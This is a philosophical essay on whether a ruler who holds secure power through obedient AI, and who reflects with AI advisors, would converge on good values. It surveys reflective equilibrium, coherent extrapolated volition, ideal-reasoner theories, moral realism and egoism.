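# Whether a small ruling group reflecting with AI advisors would converge on good values

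## What is the question, and what would count as good values?

Some researchers who study advanced AI think it could give one person, or a handful of people, lasting control of the world. Almost everything about the future would then depend on what those people wanted. They would be better equipped than any past ruler to reflect on what they wanted, with AI advisors that reason about ethics better than any human and as much time as they wished to take. Some writers on the subject expect such rulers to revise their values until they want a good world for everyone, while others expect them to make their existing values permanent.

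### The scenario

Rulers have always needed other people, who can refuse to cooperate. Even the secret Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar explains how AI could end that dependence and illustrates the danger with a fictional scenario. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists do, and its systems improve very fast. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisors. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company could seize the council and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't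 need to because every briefing and proposal already passes through systems they control.

A little further into the story, these executives have secure power, meaning control that no rival, subject or successor can threaten. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how this could happen in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. A ruler with no foreign rivals could write a constitution and train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) to enforce it. The ruler could keep copies of that AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. The ruler's death need not end this control. MacAskill asks readers to imagine Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer and staffing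 the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most new minds would be artificial, and their designers could choose their preferences. MacAskill thinks the population would probably endorse the dictatorship, so the regime could do without surveillance.

The AI in this scenario obeys its owners, unlike the AI systems in the better-known worry, which take power for their own purposes. The same technology that enforces the ruler's orders also advises the ruler, and its advice could be very good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human and to raise arguments that nobody has thought of. They picture each person running billions of simulated reflections from different starting points and by different methods, each containing millions of years of thought.

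### Idealized reflection

Reflection clearly changes what people want in small matters. Someone learns that they had a fact wrong, or notices that two of their convictions clash, and gives up something they wanted or believed. Idealized reflection is the limiting case, in which someone thinks about their values with full information, no errors of reasoning and as much time as they need. Nobody has ever done this, but the hope is that rulers with superhuman advisors could come close.

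The most widely used account of how such thinking proceeds is reflective equilibrium, a method the political philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with considered judgments, which are moral convictions formed while well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. The person then looks for general principles that fit and explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either, and keeps adjusting until the two agree. In the narrow version, this only makes the person's existing views more consistent. In the wide version, which Rawls favored, the person weighs every plausible principle and all the arguments for and against it, and may revise any conviction. Rawls allowed that this might cause a "radical shift" in someone's sense of justice.

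Rawls doubted that anyone could finish the wide version of reflective equilibrium, and unlimited time and superhuman advisors would help with that. They would help less with the requirement that the thinker have no stake in the answer, since a person who rules the world stands to gain or lose by almost any conclusion about justice. Rawls also granted that there may be no single equilibrium even for one person. Where people end up might depend on the judgments they start from or the order in which they encounter the arguments. He set that difficulty aside, but it matters a great deal if the person reflecting rules everyone else.

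The idea entered the discussion of AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute now called MIRI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want after changes such as learning this fact. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI, once people knew how to build one safely, should do this for all of humanity. It would start from what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further in each other's company.

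In a harder case than learning a fact, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but he made up that reason and actually hates Steve. Yet Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would look back on the plan with horror. The argument relies on Fred already wishing to be a better man. Yudkowsky included the condition about growing up together because people improve one another, and he did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. A ruler with no equals, surrounded by AI systems that he owns, might be almost as isolated.

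"Coherent" means that the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave matters open where they differ. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, however their wishes were extrapolated, but they might never agree on pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for including all of humanity rather than only whoever controls the AI. Programmers are ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. If the AI served only its makers, everyone would have a motive to fight over who made it. He also imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he alone should own the world. Even an utterly selfish adviser who can't have the world himself has no reason to want Dennis to have it, so the best general rule he can offer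 is to ignore such claims. Yudkowsky would tell al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a terrible mistake to distrust their present selves and extrapolate what everyone would want, and he thinks he should take the same advice. When a correspondent suggested extrapolating only what the wisest people would want, he answered that somebody would first have to define wisdom, and that programmers who used their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy.

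People sometimes speak of a dictator's CEV. The phrase is loose, because one person's wishes have nobody else's to cohere with. The proposal also loses a safeguard when it covers only one person. Under the original version, as Arbital explains, a minority who cared strongly about animals could expect to protect them, since most people would gain little from hurting them. A sole ruler's extrapolated wishes would face no such opposition. Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that, even after extrapolation, only a fifth of humanity would care about niceness, and that the rest would vote for a world in which anyone with enough computing power could create conscious beings and torture them. He thought this unlikely but called it "a real possibility", and he considered giving some trusted person an off switch.

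### What rulers would value, and what they will do

Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to act directly on people's volitions, whereas the AI in the ruler scenario follows instructions, which express decisions. Yudkowsky describes something very similar, a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred angrily tells it to stop talking back. What a ruler would value after ideal reflection is therefore a separate question from whether the ruler will reflect in that way and act on the result, which, with an obedient AI, depends on the ruler's own choice.

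The gap can be wide even for a well-meaning person. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest thought you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's, but most people would still buy the present. Explaining the arguments may not close the gap, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought, with a much better mind, might not persuade them now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

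Yudkowsky describes a volition by its distance from the person's present self. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the volition, medium if agreement would take long education and argument, and long if the person's present self would find it incomprehensible. If a ruler's extrapolated volition is generous and the distance is short, a few conversations with a good advisor might be enough for him to accept it. If the distance is long, he has to defer to a version of himself he doesn't understand, and he could refuse without making any mistake that he would recognize.

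A ruler might never do the reflection that would lead them to excellent values. Another might reflect sincerely and without error for a thousand years and still end up wanting something dreadful. Philosophical argument is mostly relevant to where ideal reflection leads. Whether real people with power would undertake it is more a question for psychology, history and research on how AI advisors behave.

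### Decent and near-best outcomes

Disagreements about rulers are often about how good the result has to be. One standard is a decent outcome, a world most people would be glad to live in. A much more demanding standard is a near-best outcome, a world that achieves most of the value it could.

Suppose a ruler cures every disease, ends poverty and leaves everyone on Earth free to live as they please for as long as they like, but fills every other galaxy within reach with shrines to himself. Most people would be glad to live in that world. A total utilitarian, who judges a world by the sum of wellbeing in it, would say that the ruler had wasted nearly all of its potential, because those galaxies could have supported an immense number of happy lives. People with more ordinary moral views might find the shrines silly but object to little else. So how far apart the two standards are depends on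 which moral view is correct.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have the demanding standard in mind. They start from the premise, which they defend in a companion essay, that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be, and he has since raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent. A contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, an online discussion of the essays, points out that a tiny fraction of the best feasible future sounds barren, even though our own world without any harm or pain might score no higher.

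Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile draws a similar distinction from the point of view of the people being ruled. People under an all-powerful ruler could be far richer than the richest are today, if the ruler allowed it, and a ruler sure of staying in power would have less reason to torture dissidents. The future might still be much worse than it could have been, because nearly everyone would have lost any say in it, and some philosophers hold that political voice and justice matter in themselves. If they are right, even a very kind ruler would deny people something important by continuing to rule.

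### Accurate values, and the motive to act on them

Calling a ruler's values good or mistaken requires a standard to judge them by. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, a ruler can be right or wrong about ethics much as one can be about arithmetic. Moral antirealists deny that there are such truths. They can still call some values better than others, but they have to say by whose standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. In a more refined form, it is better if an idealized version of you would prefer it. A subjectivist of the refined kind would say a ruler's values turn out well if they end up close to the values the subjectivist would reach by reflecting.

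Readers who find this vocabulary unhelpful can instead predict who would come to agree, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. Under the right conditions, humans, aliens and AI systems might all arrive at the same ethical views. Or perhaps only creatures that start out similar would, so that humans would agree with one another but with no one else. Readers can then ask whether they would endorse the resulting views.

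Knowing what is good is also different from caring about it, and people can care in two ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a woman named Alice who helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she is pursuing the good *de re*, meaning that she wants a particular thing she believes is good. If she would switch to the better thing, she is pursuing the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever turns out to be best. The difference hardly shows in daily life, but it would become clear if a ruler's advisors found a flaw in his life's project.

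MacAskill and Moorhouse combine these pieces into what they call "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Convergence means that people with different starting values reach the same or nearly the same values through reflection. It is widespread if most people with power take part, accurate if they come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and motivational if they are then significantly moved to promote the good *de dicto*, that is, whatever the good turns out to be. With a single ruler, the first condition is trivial because only one person has power, so the outcome depends on the other two.

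If reflection under reasonably good conditions reliably produced accurate and motivating values, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable, coming to want it and bringing most of it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection is so reliable, but they report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts held this view. Hadshar's list of arguments about concentrated power includes the claim that any dictator will reflect and end up pursuing the good. It also includes the rebuttal that a lone dictator might have very idiosyncratic values or might never reflect, and that most of the value of the future would then be lost.

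## Do theories of ethics predict that ideal reasoners agree?

Some philosophers hold that all people who reasoned perfectly would agree. If so, it matters much less who rules, provided the ruler reflects well. Michael Smith argued that ideal reasoners would share desires, and Derek Parfit argued that they would share moral beliefs, while Roderick Firth's theory requires them to share feelings of approval. Smith's claim would be the most reassuring if it were true, because a ruler could share everyone's moral beliefs and still want something else.

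### Smith on desires

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to explain how moral claims can be objective and yet move people to act. He started from the claim that you have a reason to do something if you would want yourself to do it once your desires were immune to rational criticism. Following Bernard Williams, he held that a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith added that the person must not be depressed or apathetic, and must care whether their desires fit together.

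People could meet all these conditions and still want very different things. Smith thought a desire that someone just happened to have was too arbitrary to give them a reason, so he held that a desire could do so only if every fully rational being would share it. Agreement among humans would not be enough. If everyone alive wanted only pleasure, that desire would still be arbitrary, because other creatures could have wanted something else.

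He then had to show that rational beings would agree. He reasoned that moral argument changes people's beliefs about what is desirable, and that if they are rational, their desires change to match. Better reasoners should be more sensitive to good arguments and readier to drop unsupported convictions. In the limit, they would all agree about what is desirable, and so want the same things. This conclusion depends on their beliefs converging, but two people can each become better informed and more consistent without getting any closer to each other, unless the arguments favor the same conclusions whatever each person believed at the start.

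Smith's evidence was that moral argument often produces agreement. David Sobel replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that much past agreement came from force, factual mistakes, a shared upbringing or religious authority, none of which would influence ideal reasoners. Smith needed examples of radically different cultures that came to agree because of good arguments, and he hadn't supplied any.

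In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith concedes that he never established that ideal reasoners would agree. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who believes roughly that people should act on principles they could justify to one another. If ideal reasoners agree, at most one of these two is an ideal reasoner. But Smith can't tell which, if either, by asking who started from true premises, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that there are moral truths at all. In 1994 he had tried to exclude people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now calls that attempt "a failure" and admits that he couldn't define those faults without assuming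 which conclusions were correct.

Gilbert Harman had raised a similar difficulty with the example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to stop. Smith answered that the man is arrogant to trust his own opinion over other people's. But *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that Smith requires unanimity, so a single criminal who listened humbly to every objection and still saw no reason to stop would refute him.

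Smith has since tried to derive a more limited agreement from the idea of an agent. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, in his example, succeeds in feeding off its host. An ideal agent reliably does what it has reason to do, and would do so in other circumstances too. That reliability is threatened if the agent's later desires conflict with its present ones, or if other agents get in its way. Smith concludes that ideal agents must want everyone to be able to learn and to pursue their aims, and must want not to interfere with them. Beyond that, they may want anything. He grants that these two desires are very vague, and expects people to need social rules to settle the details.

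A ruler who helped everyone and interfered with nobody would probably bring about a decent outcome, but the new argument gives little reason to expect rulers to want this. Smith considers a rival account on which an ideal agent might overpower anyone whose desires conflict with his. He objects that such an agent's success is fragile, because in slightly different circumstances the others could have stopped him. But a ruler with secure power has little to fear from slightly different circumstances. Smith also treats the desires to help and not to interfere as part of being ideal. A ruler who lacks them therefore falls short of the ideal, but it doesn't follow that he would acquire them by checking his facts and logic for longer.

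### Parfit on beliefs and Firth on approval

Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar beliefs about what matters and what they ought to do if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He was a moral realist who held, for instance, that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not they care about it. He attributed much existing disagreement to factual errors, self-interest and other things that these ideal conditions would remove, and he thought some disputed questions had no precise answer. He also argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism lead to the same principles, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

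Parfit's claim depends on the premise that careful people can recognize moral truths in something like the way they recognize mathematical truths. If they cannot, removing the distortions might only expose people's different underlying convictions. Parfit thought that if people would disagree deeply even in ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that anyone has this ability. In a 1984 passage that Sobel quotes, he wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage and that nobody could yet predict whether everyone would reach agreement, as in mathematics. The phrase "distorting influences" also raises the problem that Smith could not solve. If Parfit could attribute any persistent disagreement to distortion, no disagreement could count against his claim, and it would predict nothing.

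Firth's 1952 theory defines right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal observer. The observer knows every nonmoral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. An act is right if any such observer would approve of it. Agreement is plausible because disinterested observers aren't biased toward themselves or their own group, and otherwise normal observers share the same basic human feelings. Richard Brandt, who had studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona, doubted that even these conditions would ensure agreement. Hopi adults let children play with captured birds so roughly that the birds soon died. Brandt could find no difference between his beliefs about birds or pain and theirs that explained why this troubled him and not them.

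A ruler has a stake in what he decides, so Firth's theory at best describes what the ruler would approve of if he had none. He would first have to want to judge without regard to his own interests. Sobel notes that a theorist can guarantee agreement by counting people as having deliberated properly only if they reach the approved conclusions. Firth doesn't go that far, but the more concern for others any theorist builds into the ideal, the less the theory predicts about a ruler who starts without that concern.

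### Williams, Lewis and the limits of argument

Williams had much the same account of rational deliberation as Smith but drew a very different conclusion. In "Internal and External Reasons", he argued that people have a reason to do something only if they could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from what they already care about. He understood deliberation broadly, to include vividly imagining the options or working out what would make for an entertaining evening. People can gain and lose desires this way, but the desires they can end up with depend on the ones they start with, and Williams saw no guarantee that two people would end up with the same ones.

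In a later essay, Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly and can't see why he should be nicer to her. Other people can call him selfish or brutal. But if nothing the man cares about would lead him to change, however well he deliberated, Williams thinks they are wrong to say that he has a reason to change. An advisor to a ruler would be in a similar position to these critics. If the ruler has some affection for his subjects, or wants to deserve their admiration, the advisor can appeal to that. If he has no such concern, the advisor can still describe what his subjects suffer, but can't make it matter to him.

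David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), proposed that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it when we imagined it as fully as possible. On this theory, the same things are valuable for everyone if all humans would respond the same way. Otherwise "we" covers only the speaker and people with similar dispositions, and value is relative to that group. A commenter on *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, observes that Lewis saw why avoiding this relativism would be desirable but left open whether his theory could.

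Sobel adds that philosophers can easily mistake similar desires for agreement. Two people who both want you to have the larger slice of cake want the same state of the world, but two people who each want the larger slice for themselves have the same desire only in one sense, and their desires conflict. Smith meant agreement of the second sort, in which each person's desire has the same content from their own point of view. So if every rational being wanted only its own pleasure, that would count as convergence, and a ruler could converge with the rest of humanity while keeping everything for himself.

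Smith deals well with trivial differences in taste, since everyone could agree that people who prefer beer to wine have a reason to order beer. Sobel replies with the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but this is only a taste, because he would be happy to eat it if he came to like it. He counts his opposition to cruelty as an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even if he should come to enjoy it. Smith's kind of convergence would require people to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and then to hold the same ones, including personal ideals that nobody regards as moral, such as always dressing fashionably. A ruler's devotion to a faith or a nation would often be an ideal in this sense. If he imagined himself losing interest, he would still want to serve it in that case, so pointing out that he might have cared about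 something else gives him no reason to give it up.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

Gibbard also supplied the standard example of a person whom reasoning would not change, the ideally coherent Caligula. Named after the Roman emperor, he aims only to make others suffer, and all his beliefs and values fit together without error. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of a Sharon Street paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes three responses to him. Kantians deny that he could exist, because they think that anyone capable of acting on reasons is already committed to certain values, such as respect for human dignity. Humeans, who recognize no values that every agent must share, think that he could exist and would have a reason to torture people. Realists think that he could exist and would be wrong. Neither the Humean nor the realist view gives reason to expect that further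 reasoning would change his aim.

Parfit thought that some desires are irrational in themselves. He described a man who cares about his future pain as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to whatever happens on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought the man was obviously making a mistake. Street, a Humean, argued in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that someone who was truly like this, with no hidden inconsistency, need not be making one. If Parfit is right, Caligula has failed to notice something about suffering, and better thinking might correct him, but if Street is right, there is nothing he has failed to notice.

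Street replies to people who find her view repugnant that such a Caligula is conceivable but unlikely. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, she argues that his beliefs and attitudes would have to be in perfect harmony, which is improbable in any real person. People who enjoy cruelty usually have other attachments and make up reasons why their victims deserve it, and reflection can use both to change their minds.

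That is a fair reply to someone who fears that Street's theory excuses actual torturers. But Smith's original claim was about every possible rational being, so one possible Caligula still refutes it. The reply is also less comforting when the person has superhuman advisors and unlimited time, since he could then become more coherent than anyone has ever been. Whether he would do so by giving up his cruelty or his remaining pity is a psychological question that can't be settled from the example. And even if perfectly consistent sadists are very rare, people whose aims are merely peculiar, like the man who wants shrines to himself in every galaxy, could be common.

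One of Street's further replies is that other people would be within their rights to stop Caligula. However, they would have no means of stopping a ruler whose power was secure.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse's dilemma

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine many of these points in their Forethought essay. They argue that, whether or not moral realism is true, there is little reason to expect people to agree on accurate moral views and be motivated to act on them.

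*Should we expect moral convergence?* argues that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. Human preferences depend heavily on higher intelligence having developed in monkeys rather than in bees, lobsters or tigers, and it would be lucky if monkeys' descendants started out close to the moral truth. People who discovered that truth might therefore find that it required things they did not want to do.

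Whether they would do those things anyway depends partly on how moral beliefs motivate people. Internalists think if you sincerely believe stealing is wrong, you must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. If they are right, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, people may prefer not to learn moral facts that would move them to act against their own interests. They wonder if this is why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity. Externalists think you can believe stealing is wrong without becoming any more averse to it. If externalists are right, people could learn the moral truth and not change their behavior, like those who believe they ought to give to charity but don't.

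Internalism doesn't protect against a ruler who understands what is right but doesn't care. Leonard Dung explains why in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, and although his subject is AI, the point applies equally to a ruler. Some people might understand moral theory well enough to teach it but feel no inclination to act on it. A strict internalist denies that these amoralists sincerely judge anything right or wrong. But this is a claim about which thoughts count as moral judgments, and it doesn't make the amoralists any less dangerous.

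The realist half of the dilemma shows that people might know the truth and still ignore it, but not that they usually would. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think agreement is more likely if realism is correct. They also take seriously a theory on which goodness is a quality of certain experiences, so that anyone who has such an experience tends to see that it is good. If that theory were true, a ruler could learn which experiences are valuable by having them, but he would still have to conclude that they are just as valuable when other people have them.

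Suppose antirealism is true, and a good outcome is whatever an idealized version of you would prefer. Everyone might still agree if there were one correct way to idealize people. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that someone who doubts there are objective moral truths has no better grounds for believing in an objectively correct way to idealize people, and would naturally use the method they prefer. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe "free parameters", which are questions that facts and logic leave open, so people can answer them differently without making a mistake.

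In MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example, two people reflect until both are classical utilitarians who want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on which kinds of brains or computers produce happiness most efficiently, and on which experiences are the best ones to produce. The possible experiences include a vast number that nobody has ever had, and some that people could not have while remaining who they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, if antirealism is true, nothing in the experiences themselves settles how valuable they are. They compare the chance of agreement to that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Good advisors could settle the engineering, but the two people would still have to decide which experiences are best.

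Other free parameters include what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides wellbeing, and how to trade one good against another. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simple theories, and how far from your present views you are willing to end up. The unsigned draft points out that small differences can matter enormously. A total utilitarian might fill galaxies with brief, mildly pleasant experiences that belong to no lasting person. A critical-level utilitarian, who thinks a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, could regard each of those experiences as a loss and the whole project as a disaster.

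MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. People who start at the same spot will still be close together after 10 meters, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Even if two people walk in straight lines, a one-degree difference in direction will put them about 17 centimeters apart after 10 meters and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. People may therefore agree now only because none of them has reflected very far yet. Advanced technology would let them reflect further, because they could change their own minds and bodies and take advice from differently trained AI systems.

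The picture gives good reason to doubt that today's agreement must last. But nothing in it draws the walkers together. If both are climbing Parfit's mountain, they get closer as they go, even from opposite sides. So the picture can't settle whether there is a mountain, which is what realists and antirealists disagree about.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that agreement among humans alone, which many people expect reflection to produce, is less plausible than either almost no agreement or very broad agreement that includes aliens and AI systems. They argue that shared human preferences are too weak to fix so many free parameters, and that anything strong enough to do so, such as decisive arguments or the nature of experience, would probably have the same effect on aliens and AI systems.

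### Does the dilemma threaten a decent outcome?

The antirealist half relies on MacAskill and Moorhouse's premise that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value. Their two utilitarians would probably both cure diseases and end poverty before their disagreement about the best kind of bliss mattered. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people with different moral views listing improvements in order of priority. The first items are the same on each list because health and wealth help with almost any goal. Further down, the lists diverge, and a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other, but a decent outcome requires only the items before that point.

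A decent outcome could still be lost if the ruler applied his theory to everything. A life designed only for pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, and many people would not be glad to have such a life. But a ruler could easily avoid imposing it on them. Some moral views can be almost fully satisfied with very few resources, and leaving the people who hold them a planet, or even the whole Milky Way, would use only a tiny share of what the universe contains. Free parameters endanger a decent outcome only if the ruler refuses to set aside even that much.

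On the realist half of the dilemma, if the moral truth is as alien as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, a ruler who found and obeyed it might create a near-best world that most people would hate to live in. A ruler who never learned it, or learned it and didn't care, might still treat people well because he was fond of them. Ordinary kindness could be enough for a decent outcome, even without any wish to do whatever turns out to be best. The danger is a ruler who starts with too little kindness or wants others to suffer, and the dilemma has no bearing on how common such people are.

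### What professional philosophers believe

Nobody can survey ideal reasoners, but surveys of professional philosophers show how far people who reflect for a living agree. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 37 percent accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32 percent toward deontology and 31 percent toward consequentialism, with some choosing more than one. About 62 percent favored moral realism and 26 percent antirealism. Dung reports almost the same split, 65 to 26, among specialists in metaethics, the field that studies what moral claims are.

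Expecting a ruler to do what is right merely because he has discovered it requires accepting internalism as well as realism. Only 41 percent of the specialists favored internalism, while 45 percent favored externalism. If answers to the two questions were independent, about 27 percent would favor both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

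These numbers seem to count against convergence, since centuries of argument have left philosophers divided almost evenly among three families of theory. But a philosopher's career is very short compared with the reflection that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, and the questions may be too hard for human brains. They quote Nick Bostrom, who compares celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. The labels may also exaggerate the disagreement, because people with different theories often agree about what to do in a particular case.

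The majority for realism is no better evidence of agreement, because two realists can hold opposite views about what the moral truth is. Philosophers also learn from one another and often train in similar departments, so some of their shared views may come from their education rather than from the arguments. And the survey didn't measure how many philosophers would act on their beliefs if they controlled the world.

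## Would a selfish ruler reason their way to caring about everyone?

### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, a character named Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon predicts that a just man and an unjust man would behave identically if each had such a ring, because anyone would take whatever he safely could.

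The story supports a theory about where justice comes from. According to this theory, people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and they most fear being wronged with no means of revenge. Most people are too weak to be sure of getting away with wronging others or to be safe from being wronged themselves, so they agree not to wrong each other and call the agreement justice. Anyone strong enough to do without the agreement would be mad to accept it. Glaucon doesn't believe this theory, but he can't refute it and wants Socrates to.

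Socrates spends much of the Republic arguing that just people are happier. In Book IX he describes the tyrant as the most miserable of men, partly because the tyrant lives in terror. Socrates compares him to a slave owner whom a god sets down in a wilderness with his family and fifty slaves, with no free neighbors to protect him. A ruler whose power is secure would not have this fear. Socrates also thinks that tyrants are slaves to appetites they can never satisfy, which could be true of even the safest ruler. But this only gives the ruler a reason to control his appetites, and he could do that while still treating everyone else as a means to his own ends.

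### Why Sidgwick thought egoism survives reflection

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick spent decades on this question. *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874 and in its seventh edition by 1907, compares rational egoism with utilitarianism. Rational egoism is the view that people have most reason to do what is best for themselves. Utilitarianism requires impartial concern, which means giving weight to everyone's interests whatever their relation to oneself. Sidgwick found it as certain as any axiom of arithmetic that he ought to promote the happiness of all, but he couldn't show that an egoist was making a mistake.

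Sidgwick saw that an egoist can reject the obvious argument for caring about everyone. The argument starts from the claim that the egoist's happiness is good, and not just good for him. If he accepts this, he has to admit that other people's happiness is good in the same way, because there is no impartial reason to prefer his. But he can say instead that his happiness is only the rational aim for him. Sidgwick thought the distinction between one person and another was "real and fundamental", and he saw no way to prove that it shouldn't determine what each person ultimately aims at. He himself accepted impartial benevolence as self-evident, but still thought it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to it.

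Philosophers call this deadlock the dualism of practical reason. It would disappear if doing one's duty were always in one's interest, as it would be under a God who rewarded and punished people appropriately. Sidgwick looked in his moral convictions for assurance that duty is rewarded, but found only a wish that it were. Without that assurance, he wrote, practical reason would be "divided against itself" whenever duty and self-interest conflicted, and people would act on whichever non-rational impulses were stronger. Ross Harrison notes in *The sanctions of utilitarianism* that Sidgwick ended the first edition by confessing that his whole project had failed.

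Sidgwick expected conflicts between self-interest and duty to be rare. For most people they are, because the law, their reputation and their need for help usually give them selfish reasons to behave decently. A ruler whom nobody can punish or reward has none of these incentives, so he would face such conflicts all the time. If Sidgwick is right that reason cannot settle them, the ruler could reflect perfectly and choose either self-interest or duty without error, and his choice would depend on how much sympathy he happened to have.

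Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to break the tie between egoism and benevolence by explaining away egoism. They argue that natural selection would have made egoism seem reasonable to us whether or not it was true, but that it is harder to see how selection could have produced a belief in benevolence toward everyone. Peter Andes, in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, replies that benevolence can be explained away too, and that such explanations are irrelevant to the dualism anyway. Such explanations also seem unlikely to move a ruler much. If his advisors told him that he cared about himself only because his ancestors had needed to, he could reply that his dislike of pain has the same origin and that knowing this doesn't stop him from disliking it.

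### Attempts to refute the egoist

In 1970 Thomas Nagel argued that egoism resembles imprudence. An egoist forgets that he is only one person among others, much as someone who ignores next year's toothache because it doesn't hurt yet forgets that the present is only one time among others. In his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel relied more directly on what pain is like. He imagines several people with severe burns in a hospital. One of them understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why the man groaning in the next bed has a reason to take one too. But he asks how the other man's pain could give *him* a reason to want anything. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the awfulness of the other man's pain is the reason.

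Nagel considers three views of pain: that it is not bad at all, bad only for the person who has it, or simply bad. The first is very hard to believe while watching someone about to put a hand on a hot stove. The second, which an egoist would choose, oddly implies that I have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache but that there is no reason for me to have one. Nagel also points out that wanting pain to stop isn't a personal project in the way that wanting to run a marathon is. People want pain to stop because of how it feels, and it feels that way to whoever has it. He therefore thinks that anyone who denies that pain is simply bad has to justify the denial.

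If Nagel is right, the pain of a powerless subject gives the ruler a reason to relieve it, even if the subject can never do anything for him. But Nagel admits that an egoist, though unreasonable, does not contradict himself. If a ruler found it quite credible that pain is bad only for the person who feels it, his advisors could not prove him wrong. In *Nagelian arguments against egoism* (2002), Stuart Rachels examined several arguments that appear in Nagel's work and concluded that all but one "fail utterly". The exception appeals to introspection. When I attend to my pain, I seem to have a reason to end it that does not depend on the pain being mine. Rachels thinks this provides some grounds for rejecting egoism, and a ruler could check whether his own pain seems that way to him.

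Nagel's claim is also limited to physical pain and pleasure, and it leaves open how far people may put their own interests first. A ruler could accept it and still favor himself enormously. But someone who owned the world could easily afford painkillers for every hospital, so even a faint concern for other people's pain would be enough to make him supply them.

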